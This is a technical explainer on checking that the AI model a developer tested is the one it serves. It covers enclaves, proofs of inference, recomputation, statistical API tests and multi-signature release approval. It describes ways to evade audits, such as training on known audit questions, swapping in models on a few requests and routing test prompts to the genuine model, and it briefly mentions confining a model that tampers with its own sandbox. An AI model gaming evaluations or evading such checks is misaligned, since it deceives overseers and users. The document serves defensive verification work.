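Many safety tests send hundreds of requests at once, which spreads this fixed overhead over a lot of work. Tarn could therefore expect an overhead of a few per cent with adapted software. The overhead would be larger for long conversations held one at a time, where the GPU has little other work to spread it over. At the 4 to 15 GB per second that Verma and Drean measured, Heron's 70 GB of weights would reach the GPU in under 20 seconds. Software for attestation and encrypted connections adds a little more overhead. *OpenPcc* (2026)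 describes an open-source system of this kind, which added a single-digit percentage overhead to each request on an H100 running an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

### Tests that look inside the model

Some evaluators want to examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, ordinary testing can't reliably detect problems such as hidden capabilities and incompletely removed dangerous knowledge. Developers refuse this access because it could expose trade secrets. The paper proposes running tests of the model's internals in confidential hardware, with a standard interface that gives evaluators selected internal signals but not the weights. Controls would limit how much data can leave, because an evaluator who copied out enough signals might be able to reconstruct part of the model.

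Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has argued for this kind of secure access since *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). It has now tested a similar approach with Tinfoil, running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The evaluators used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out the model's activations (the intermediate numbers in its calculations) as each layer runs.

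Tinfoil's account, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, gives the overhead as 33% to 38%. Its table is more precise. Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with vllm-lens. The 38% appears to come from a different model, for which the table also gives running times:

| Setup | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Difference |
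|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Commands sent one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Commands sent one at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

vllm-lens needs to run Python code at each layer, but a recorded graph never runs that code. The tool therefore switches recording off, and the encrypted link then delays every command the processor sends. The middle row shows that switching recording off accounts for almost all of the overhead, and that copying the activations adds only a few points.

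The table also shows that switching recording off slows the model more than confidential mode does. It made the model take about 3.5 times as long even without an enclave. A better version of the tool could turn off recording only for the layers under study, which McCann-Sayles and Verma leave for future work. An evaluator who can already accept the slowdown from this kind of test can probably accept the extra slowdown from running it in an enclave.

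This test used H200 GPUs, and according to Verma and Drean, GPUs of that generation don't encrypt the links between them in confidential mode. Blackwell GPUs do, so they would be a better choice for a developer worried about someone tampering with the machine.

### Attesting training, fine-tuning and quantisation

*PAL*M* extends signed measurements to more of a model's history. For each operation, the enclave hashes the inputs and outputs, then has the Intel processor sign the hashes together with the operation's name and a fresh number from whoever requested the proof. If the operation used a GPU, the proof also includes evidence about the GPU. Proofs can be chained, so one could show that a model came from a certain dataset and another that the same model gave a certain answer.

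Training data is harder to hash securely than a model's files. A large dataset may not fit in the enclave's memory, so the software fetches records from an ordinary disk in random order. If the enclave hashed the dataset first and read it again during training, the host could change records in between. The enclave therefore has to hash each record as it arrives, but the result of an ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records.

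*PAL*M* solves this with a multiset hash. The software turns each record into a very large number and multiplies all the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime *q*:

digest = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*dₙ* ‖ *n*) mod *q*

Here *dᵢ* is record number *i*, and *h* turns the record and its position, joined together, into a number. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so random sampling doesn't affect the digest. If *h* left out the position, a dishonest host could swap records 3 and 7 when the software asked for them, without changing the product. That would give the host some control over the order of the training data, which can change how a model turns out.

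The overheads below are increases in running time over the same job in an enclave without these measurements, calculated from the times reported in the paper. They don't include the overhead of confidential mode.

| Operation | What the report ties together | Model tested | Data in memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dataset, settings, model design, tokenizer and trained model | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.01% | 6% |
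| Fine-tuning | Original model, tokenizer, settings, dataset and new model | Three models, about 4 to 8 billion weights | 0.1–0.2% | 1–2% |
| Quantisation | Original model, tokenizer, settings, method and converted model | Llama-3.1-8B | 5%, no dataset | – |
| Exam-question test | Model, tokenizer, test data and score | The same three models | 1–3% | 8–13% |

The multiset hash takes a little over two milliseconds per record. This hardly matters in fine-tuning, where the GPU takes hundreds of milliseconds per record, but it adds up in a test with thousands of short questions. A test set is usually small enough to keep in memory, so Tarn could avoid most of that delay. Hashing the model also makes proofs for single answers slow. One answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds with a proof and under 15 without, whereas a proof covering a session of 50 prompts added 13% to the time.

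Attested quantisation looks practical for a company like Halden. On Llama-3.1-8B it added about 39 seconds to a 13-minute job, and it would replace the engineer's signature on Heron's conversion record with one from the hardware. Attested training is much further from practical use. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and *PAL*M* leaves training across many machines for future work.

Its evaluation report also has no separate entry for the system prompt or sampling settings, so a reader would have to look for them in the measured software. Halden and Tarn would do better to give each its own digest, as they do in their evaluation record.

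### Google's double-blind evaluations

Google has gone furthest in using an enclave to test a secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google's pilot on 27 August. "Double-blind" means that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. The main aim was to keep the prompts out of future training data, because a model trained on the questions can score well without being any safer.

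AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried an earlier version of the setup on GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset.

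Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave, which gives it the power to switch the machine off but no other privileges.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on its software and checks it.
3. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and test code.
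4. Each side reviews the other's code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, runs nothing until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them.

The fourth step is difficult because the code may be secret. Google's code might reveal how Gemini works, but hidden code could copy the prompts out of the enclave. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions. Those functions can do arithmetic, for example, but can't send anything over a network.

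Google couldn't fully do this for Gemini because removing its proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same measurement, because each build uses private signing keys.

A more serious problem is that Google owned both the model and the cloud in the pilot, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, which is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the result. They acknowledge that Google's multiple roles increase the trust placed in it, and they plan to revisit the arrangement. An evaluator worried about Google would want an independent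 service to check the report and, preferably, another company's machines to run the evaluation.

The pilot didn't tie the tested weights to the public Gemini service. Google streamed the weights into the enclave at start-up, but the paper describes no digest of them and no comparison with the model that customers use, so the public has only Google's word that the two are the same. The omission is understandable because the project's aim was secrecy. A future version could identify the tested weights by hashing them as they arrive and publishing the digest. Matching that digest to the public service might take more work, because Google also runs Gemini on its own TPU chips, which may need a differently converted copy of the weights.

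AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them outside the enclave, so the hardware attestation didn't cover the score. The paper doesn't publish the results. Using human judges needn't be a flaw, since they are often better than an automatic grader at assessing harmful content. But the enclave should then sign a digest of the complete set of answers, and AVERI should include that digest when it signs its score.

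Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could confine a highly capable model, because if the model altered its own weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. An ordinary measurement is taken at start-up and wouldn't detect such a change, so this would need extra software that keeps checking while the model runs.

The paper found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the pilot. It puts the computing overhead at under 5%, citing NVIDIA. Halden and Tarn could reduce this legal and review work by agreeing on the software and contract once and reusing them for each new version of Heron.

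### When the service isn't attested

Suppose Halden runs step 48,200 through Tarn's test in an enclave and publishes the 97% refusal rate with a valid hardware signature, but then serves step 52,000 through its ordinary API. Everything in the transparency log is still correct, and no user can tell that the score belongs to another model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, made the same point when it argued for hardware-backed governance. Without such hardware, it said, even a well-meaning developer whose model met the safety requirements can't prove that it deployed that model.

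An enclave lets auditors know which weights they are testing. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that it lets them know they are testing "the correct weights", but that depends on what Halden ships, which may not exist yet when the test takes place.

An attested test can make matters slightly worse if people misread it. A hardware signature looks more impressive than a line in a system card, and a buyer may not notice that it covers a machine that shut down months ago. Halden should publish the model digest next to the score and state plainly whether attestation can prove that the public servers use the same weights.

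The digest still has some value without attested servers, because Halden can't change it later. If Halden released Heron's weights, anyone could hash the download and compare. A regulator with the power to demand files could do the same, and so could a hosting company or an employee with access to production storage. Halden would risk being caught if it cheated, but ordinary API customers would depend on one of these parties to check and report a mismatch.

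A matching model digest doesn't cover the rest of the served configuration, even when the servers are attested. The toxicity test in *Attestable Audits* used a system prompt that told Llama to be a helpful assistant. If a company served the same weights with a different prompt, the digest would still match, but the toxicity rate might differ. The servers therefore also have to attest the system prompt, routing and other settings.

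If attesting every server is too expensive, Halden could keep a single attested server running the tested copy of Heron. Tarn could send the same prompts to that server and to the public API and compare the answers. This wouldn't prove whether the weights match, since servers running the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt, but a large or persistent difference would give Tarn good grounds to ask Halden for an explanation.

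## Checking a served model without trusted hardware

Even if Halden can't attest its public servers, or Tarn doesn't trust the chip makers, there are three other ways to check which weights produce Heron's answers. Halden can attach a mathematical proof to an answer. An auditor who holds the tested weights can rerun some requests. Anyone with an account can compare the API's answers with answers from a source they trust.

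| Method | What the checker needs | What Halden has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | A commitment to the tested weights | Usually, serve an all-integer version of Heron and spend many times the normal computation on each proof | Covers only answers that come with a proof |
| Recomputation | The weights, the prompts and similar hardware | Use agreed random seeds and keep records | Rounding differences can hide small changes |
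| Statistical tests | Trusted answers for comparison | Nothing | Misses subtle or rare substitutions |

### What a proof of inference shows

A proof starts with a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. Halden computes C = Commit(W; ρ), where W stands for Heron's weights and ρ is a random value, and publishes C. A commitment needs two properties:

- **Hiding:** C reveals nothing about W.
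- **Binding:** nobody can feasibly open the same C to two different sets of weights.

The salted digest of Tarn's private requests is a simple commitment. An unsalted digest of Heron's weights is binding but not fully hiding.

When a user sends a prompt x and gets back an answer y, Halden proves that it knows a W and a ρ for which

C = Commit(W; ρ) and y = F(W, x, r).

F is the exact calculation that the server performs. The seed r determines the random choices between words, and Halden must not be able to choose it. C, x, r and y are public. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about W and ρ except that they are consistent with these public values.

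Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of sums of products, and many provers handle these with a protocol called sumcheck, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain. Here is a tiny example:

1. Halden claims that g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + 4y + xy, added up over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1, comes to 23.
2. It sends p(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 8 + 7x. Tarn checks that p(0) + p(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
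3. Tarn picks a random value for x, say 5. Halden now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = p(5) = 43.
4. It sends q(y) = g(5, y) = 17 + 9y. Tarn checks that q(0) + q(1) = 17 + 26 = 43 and picks a random value for y, say 2.
5. Tarn checks that g(5, 2) really equals q(2), which is 35.

If Halden claimed 24 instead, it would have to send a false line in the second step, such as 8 + 8x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always gives a wrong value. Halden would then have to defend that wrong value in the next round, and the last step would expose it. A sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only n rounds. In a real proof, g comes from Heron's weights and intermediate results, and the commitment lets Halden prove the single value that Tarn needs at the end. The random numbers usually come from a hash of the earlier messages, so Halden can produce the proof alone and anyone can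 check it later.

The proof contains no reference to an evaluation, so someone has to connect C to the weights that Tarn tested. If Tarn has the files and gets ρ from Halden, it can compute C itself. If Tarn doesn't have the files, Halden can produce proofs against the same C for its answers to Tarn's test questions. Without this step, Halden could commit to a different model and still produce valid proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which presents a proof system for closed models, cites a demonstration that a provider can commit to a nominally large model after zeroing many of its weights.

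### What proofs cost in 2026

Proving has become much faster. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that handles 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, using one GPU. The table converts reported times to tokens per second. Its first three rows come from Xia and colleagues, and the FlashProve row comes from Solberg's account of that system, which Anthropic developed.

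| System | Model | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 2.9 | CPU server |
| A vendor's prover | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | One H100 GPU |

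These systems differ in what they prove. Sable's proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each word and the decision to stop. FlashProve's proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens by default, but checks only the token that follows it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and proving the answer to a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the same request to Heron would take a little over three minutes to prove and cost about 14 cents. Proving ten million such requests a day would cost $1.4 million a day, so Halden would probably prove only a sample.

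The proofs are also large. One for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, which is fine for an auditor but not for someone using a phone. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, which is a bigger problem for Halden. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and intends the current version for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 19 MB, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

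Both systems replace the model with a version that calculates only in integers, because ordinary floating-point results vary from machine to machine. Sable also works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, which could let wrong results pass if numbers wrap around. A check modulo 7, for example, would accept 2 as the sum of 5 and 4. Sable limits the size of every intermediate number to prevent this.

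Converting a model to integers changes its behaviour. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Those losses in ability are small, but refusals may not be preserved as well, so Tarn would need to run its safety tests on the integer Heron, as it did on the 8-bit copy.

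Some researchers have tried to make verification faster by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-weight Llama model. The paper's own protocol commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along a path through the network. This spot check takes 12 milliseconds, but it gives weaker assurance than a full proof and discloses some of the weights each time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers. It has handled a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same size as Heron, but only in a single run with test parameters.

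A valid proof can also be attached to the wrong request. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score other models' answers. The researchers changed the details around an ordinary proof of inference in six ways, and the proof remained valid each time. Their own system also ties the proof to the request, the numerical settings and the checking software, and it rejected all the substitutions they tried. It took 50 to 206 seconds per score for models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

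Their prototype starts after the software has turned text into numbers, so it doesn't cover the tokenizer. A similar proof for Heron would leave Halden free to alter the tokenizer or the chat template. If Halden adds a secret system prompt to the user's message, x is no longer what the user typed, so the proof also has to cover a committed system prompt.

### When the developer knows the test in advance

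Halden could also use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a test result without revealing its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves results about a committed checkpoint on text an auditor chooses. For a 512-token challenge, the parts of the calculation it covers took 15.7 seconds on a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds on one with 13 billion.

Such a certificate may mean very little if the developer saw the test first. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed how a developer could pass a cryptographic audit, without breaking any cryptography, using a model that performs terribly on everything else. The proofs correctly showed that the committed model scored well on a particular dataset. The weakness was the assumption that it would score equally well on new data of the same kind.

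The main example is an insurance company that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It gets the audit questions before committing to a model and builds its training data from them. The data includes each audit question with its correct answer, along with slightly altered copies that are all marked "deny", whatever the right answer is. The company then trains a decision tree on this data in the usual way. The tree answers the audit questions correctly and denies nearly every other claim. A proof of honest training wouldn't help, because the company rigged only the data, not the training.

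Luck and colleagues tried versions of this attack on six public datasets, mostly with 1,000 audit questions. To attack accuracy audits, they gave the altered copies the wrong answer instead of always "deny". One model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh data. In attacks on fairness audits, models showed almost no difference between men and women on the audit data but almost the largest possible difference in use. The attacks also worked when the developer knew only a small fraction of the audit data. Two common statistical tests comparing the rigged training data with the audit data did not detect the attacks.

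Neural networks were harder to rig. On one dataset they averaged 89% on the audit and 70% on other data. These were small models making yes-or-no predictions from tables, so the numbers don't apply to a model like Heron. But a language model can also memorise test questions, and a developer under pressure to launch has a strong incentive to allow it.

A third attack needs no audit data and targets proofs that training protected people's privacy by adding random noise. The noise required depends on how much one person's record can affect the model, so a developer can weaken the protection by including several copies of the same record. The proof still verifies because the training software ran as specified.

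Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of those papers simply don't specify whether the developer commits before or after seeing the data. The remedy is to fix the order:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of test questions and sends it over.
3. The developer proves the committed model's score on that sample.

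With n independent questions, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, that chance is under 0.1%. If Tarn drew its 1,200 requests at random from the kind of requests it cares about, the margin would be about 4.7 points, with at most a 1% chance that the true rate falls outside it.

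The same reasoning applies to tests that use no cryptography. Halden should commit to Heron's final weights before Tarn sends its first request. Tarn also needs new requests for each version, unless an enclave keeps Halden from reading the requests.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

An auditor who has the weights can avoid the computation that proofs require by repeating some of the model's work. Tarn takes a prompt and the answer that Halden's server gave, runs the tested version of Heron on both, and checks whether Heron would plausibly have written that answer. Tarn can feed the whole text through the model at once and get the probabilities at every position, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again word by word.

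Exact comparison rarely works, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps varies. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds back down to 100 after each addition. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. The order may depend on the GPU model, its software or how many other requests it is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

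*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the software always picked the most likely token. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial APIs, also set to pick the most likely token, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

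Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by agreeing on the random seed in advance. Many servers choose each token by giving every candidate a score ℓ from the model, adding random noise g multiplied by a temperature setting T, and taking the highest total. If Tarn knows the seed, it can recreate the noise exactly. Any remaining difference must come from the model's scores. The check has four steps:

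1. At each position, Tarn computes ℓ + T·g for every candidate token.
2. It subtracts the total for the token that Halden's server chose from the highest total. The result is zero if both computers chose the same token.
3. It caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens.
4. It compares the average with a threshold.

If Tarn's top token beats the server's choice by 0.02, for example, rounding is a likely explanation, but a gap of 3 would be very suspicious.

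To set the threshold, Tarn runs the correct model on trusted machines of each type that Halden is allowed to use. This shows the range of differences that honest servers produce, so Tarn can choose a threshold that only 1% of honest batches would exceed. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The method could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting less precise storage of the model's working memory took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

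A wide tolerance makes small changes harder to detect. When the researchers accepted several types of hardware as honest, the basic method could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in temperature on the largest model. One popular software package differed from the reference about as much as deliberately lowering the precision did, so they left it out of the honest group. Halden and Tarn would have to agree beforehand which software counts as acceptable. The experiments didn't test two checkpoints from late in the same training run, which might differ by even less than these changes.

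The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, Tarn could check only whether the answers were about as probable as Heron's usually are. Karvonen and colleagues got a 4-bit model past that simpler check by adjusting its temperature, but their seeded check still detected the model.

A second method compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. It suits a customer who suspects a provider of saving money, because the provider would have to run the right model anyway to produce the right activations. It is much less useful against a saboteur, who could write dangerous answers with another model, run the real Heron over the text and submit genuine activations.

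Halden could remove most of the rounding problem by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Tarn could then require an exact match on identical hardware. However, according to *FlashProve-Next*, one library that makes results reproducible slows a single GPU by 58–98% at 32-bit precision.

The main obstacle for closed models is that Tarn needs access to both Heron's weights and the users' prompts. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which helps an auditor who has the weights, but the company can switch this off. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI's API returned them for the top twenty tokens and Anthropic's returned none.

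### Statistical tests through the API

Without the weights, an auditor can still ask whether two sets of answers seem to come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the API, and the same number from a trusted copy. They count how many positions in two answers have the same token. If the API runs the right model, answers from the two sources should resemble each other as much as answers from one source do. The test statistic is

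average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

To find out how large this value gets by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate it each time. The test flags the provider if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, so it wrongly flags an honest provider about 5% of the time.

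In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the median chance of detection was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The difference could come from compression, a bug or another model, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

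*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. The auditor also runs the prompt 100 times on their own trusted copy of the model. They score all the answers by how unusual the words are for the trusted model, then note where the API's answer ranks among the 100. Over many prompts, an honest API's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. If too many fall near one end, something has changed. The prompts can look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the audit.

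Zhu and colleagues ran both tests with 100 API calls against a provider that substitutes a different model on only some requests. The figures below are the chance of detection, averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%.

| What the provider substituted | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
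| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 85.8–89.3% | 75.3–81.6% |

Each test is designed to raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 4.9% is no better than guessing. Both tests work well against a model that behaves very differently but poorly against a careful copy.

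Cai and colleagues explain that subtle swaps are hard to detect because an 8-bit model gives nearly the same answers as the original. Classifiers trained on 10,000 texts per model version told compressed models from full ones with 48% to 52% accuracy, which is close to chance. Benchmark scores were no better at separating them. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking a model its name gives even weaker evidence, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

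A swap is even harder to detect when the provider mixes answers from the original model and a modified copy. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model and the rest from the original, Model Equality Testing caught the swap only about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

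Harmless differences cause false alarms too. One provider's Mistral endpoint failed Zhu and colleagues' version of Model Equality Testing every time because the endpoint left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the failure rate to 21%.

Zhu and colleagues' test needs a local copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it to check Heron. Model Equality Testing needs only trusted samples. Tarn could save Heron's answers from the private API during the evaluation and compare them with the public API's answers after launch, using the same settings. This is probably the easiest useful check for an evaluator without the weights, and more informative than backend codes like OpenAI's, which changed too often to identify a model. But it wouldn't detect the problem if Halden served the same wrong model both times.

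*Real Money, Fake Models* used official APIs as the reference in the same way. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 failed on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a provider, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, which would help an auditor distinguish a reseller that diverts a few requests from one that diverts them all.

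### The odds of catching a swap

Suppose a substituted model answers a share q of Heron's requests, and a check on one of those requests detects the substitution with probability d. A check on a randomly chosen request then detects it with probability qd, so n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ.

Here are the results for 1,000 checks. The last column gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the swap when d = 0.5.

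| Share of requests swapped | All miss, d = 0.5 | All miss, d = 1 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.004% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 37% | 5,990 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 99.0% | About 599,000 |

Sampling is therefore very good at catching broad swaps. If Halden replaced Heron on even 1% of requests, a thousand modest checks would almost certainly detect it. If the swap affected only 0.001% of requests, even a perfect cryptographic proof (d = 1) would miss it 99% of the time, because a thousand checks would rarely include a swapped request. On a service with ten million requests a day, 0.001% is still 100 requests, which is plenty for targeting one customer or one subject.

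If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 1,000 checks will produce about ten false alarms and, at q = 1% and d = 0.5, about five real ones. Tarn would have to investigate each alarm with a longer test before accusing anyone. Proofs and exact recomputation largely avoid false alarms.

The formula also assumes that the checks are a random sample of real traffic. If Tarn sends its own prompts from its own account, and the swap affects only users in another country, q is zero for Tarn however many prompts it sends. Halden could address this by publishing a digest of each day's requests and answers before Tarn chooses which to inspect. Halden then couldn't treat the chosen requests differently, but Tarn would be able to read some users' conversations.

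A customer who fears being singled out would do better to check their own requests, since nearly all of them might go to the substituted model. If Halden attached a proof to every answer, or kept enough information for an auditor to rerun any answer later, that customer could have suspicious answers examined even if a random sample missed them.

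## Splitting and exposing the power to sign

The checks described so far compare Heron with a digest that somebody at Halden approved. If one engineer can approve a digest alone, they can sign an untested checkpoint, and a server running it will pass any check that relies only on Halden's signature. Halden can limit this power by requiring several people to sign each release. It can also publish every signature so that others can notice one that shouldn't exist.

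### Three signatures out of five

In a k-of-n scheme, n people hold signing keys and a release needs signatures from at least k of them. Suppose Halden appoints five signers and requires three signatures. Each signer has a 5% chance of being corrupt, which here includes being bribed, threatened or hacked. If the signers are independent, the chance that exactly j of them are corrupt is

C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5−j),

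where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five. For j = 3 this is 10 × 0.000125 × 0.9025, or 0.113%. Adding the chances for four and five corrupt signers brings the total to about 0.12%. A single signer would be corrupt 5% of the time, which is 43 times as often.

Requiring more signatures has a cost, because a corrupt signer can also refuse to sign:

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt signers can approve a release alone | Chance that they can block every release |
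|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A blocked release is usually less harmful than a bad one, because Halden would notice it at once and could replace the signer. This favors requiring four signatures. But holidays, illness and lost keys also block releases, and are much more common than corruption. With three of five, Halden can still release a model when any two signers are away.

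### Signers who fail together

The 0.12% figure is right only if the signers are independent. Suppose three of them report to the same manager, who could pressure them all into signing and who also has a 5% chance of being corrupt. The risk is then about 5.1%, roughly what it would be if Halden used one signer.

Shared equipment has a similar effect. If all five signers use laptops set up from one software image, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with that image, the overall risk rises to about 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures wouldn't bring it below 1%. Several people can also fall for the same trick. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, foreign agents use one phishing campaign to get the credentials of several engineers at an AI company.

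The tool that displays the digest is especially dangerous. Signers can't recognise Heron from 140 GB of weights, so they rely on a 64-character digest shown next to a label such as "Heron, step 48,200". If they all use the same tool, whoever controls it can get five honest people to sign the wrong model.

Attackers used this method to steal about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed several signatures, and the attackers obtained three valid ones, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that they tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions rather than attacking the signature scheme. They broke into a developer's computer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the page, and added code that did nothing unusual until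 Bybit moved money out of that wallet. The page then showed a routine transfer while the signers' hardware devices received a different transaction.

The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators found the code on every computer involved in signing. The signers could still have caught the attack by checking the transaction's full details on the hardware devices, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without doing so.

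Halden's signers should therefore each fetch Heron's files and calculate the digest themselves, preferably with at least two independently written programs. They should compare the result with the evaluation record and with the digest on the signing device's own screen. It would also help to choose signers from different departments, including someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

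### Separate signatures or one threshold signature

The simplest way to run a k-of-n scheme is to give each signer a separate key. The release gate has a list of the five public keys and counts the valid signatures on the manifest. It has to count each key only once, or one person could sign three times.

In a threshold signature scheme, the signers instead hold shares of a single private key, and any k of them can produce one ordinary signature. Here is a small example of how sharing works, with three people, any two of whom are enough:

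1. The secret is 7. A computer picks a random line that has the value 7 at zero, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x.
2. It gives the three people the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.
3. One share alone is useless, because lines through that point can have any value at zero.
4. Two shares determine the line. The first two people can calculate 2 × 10 − 13 = 7.

A three-of-five scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

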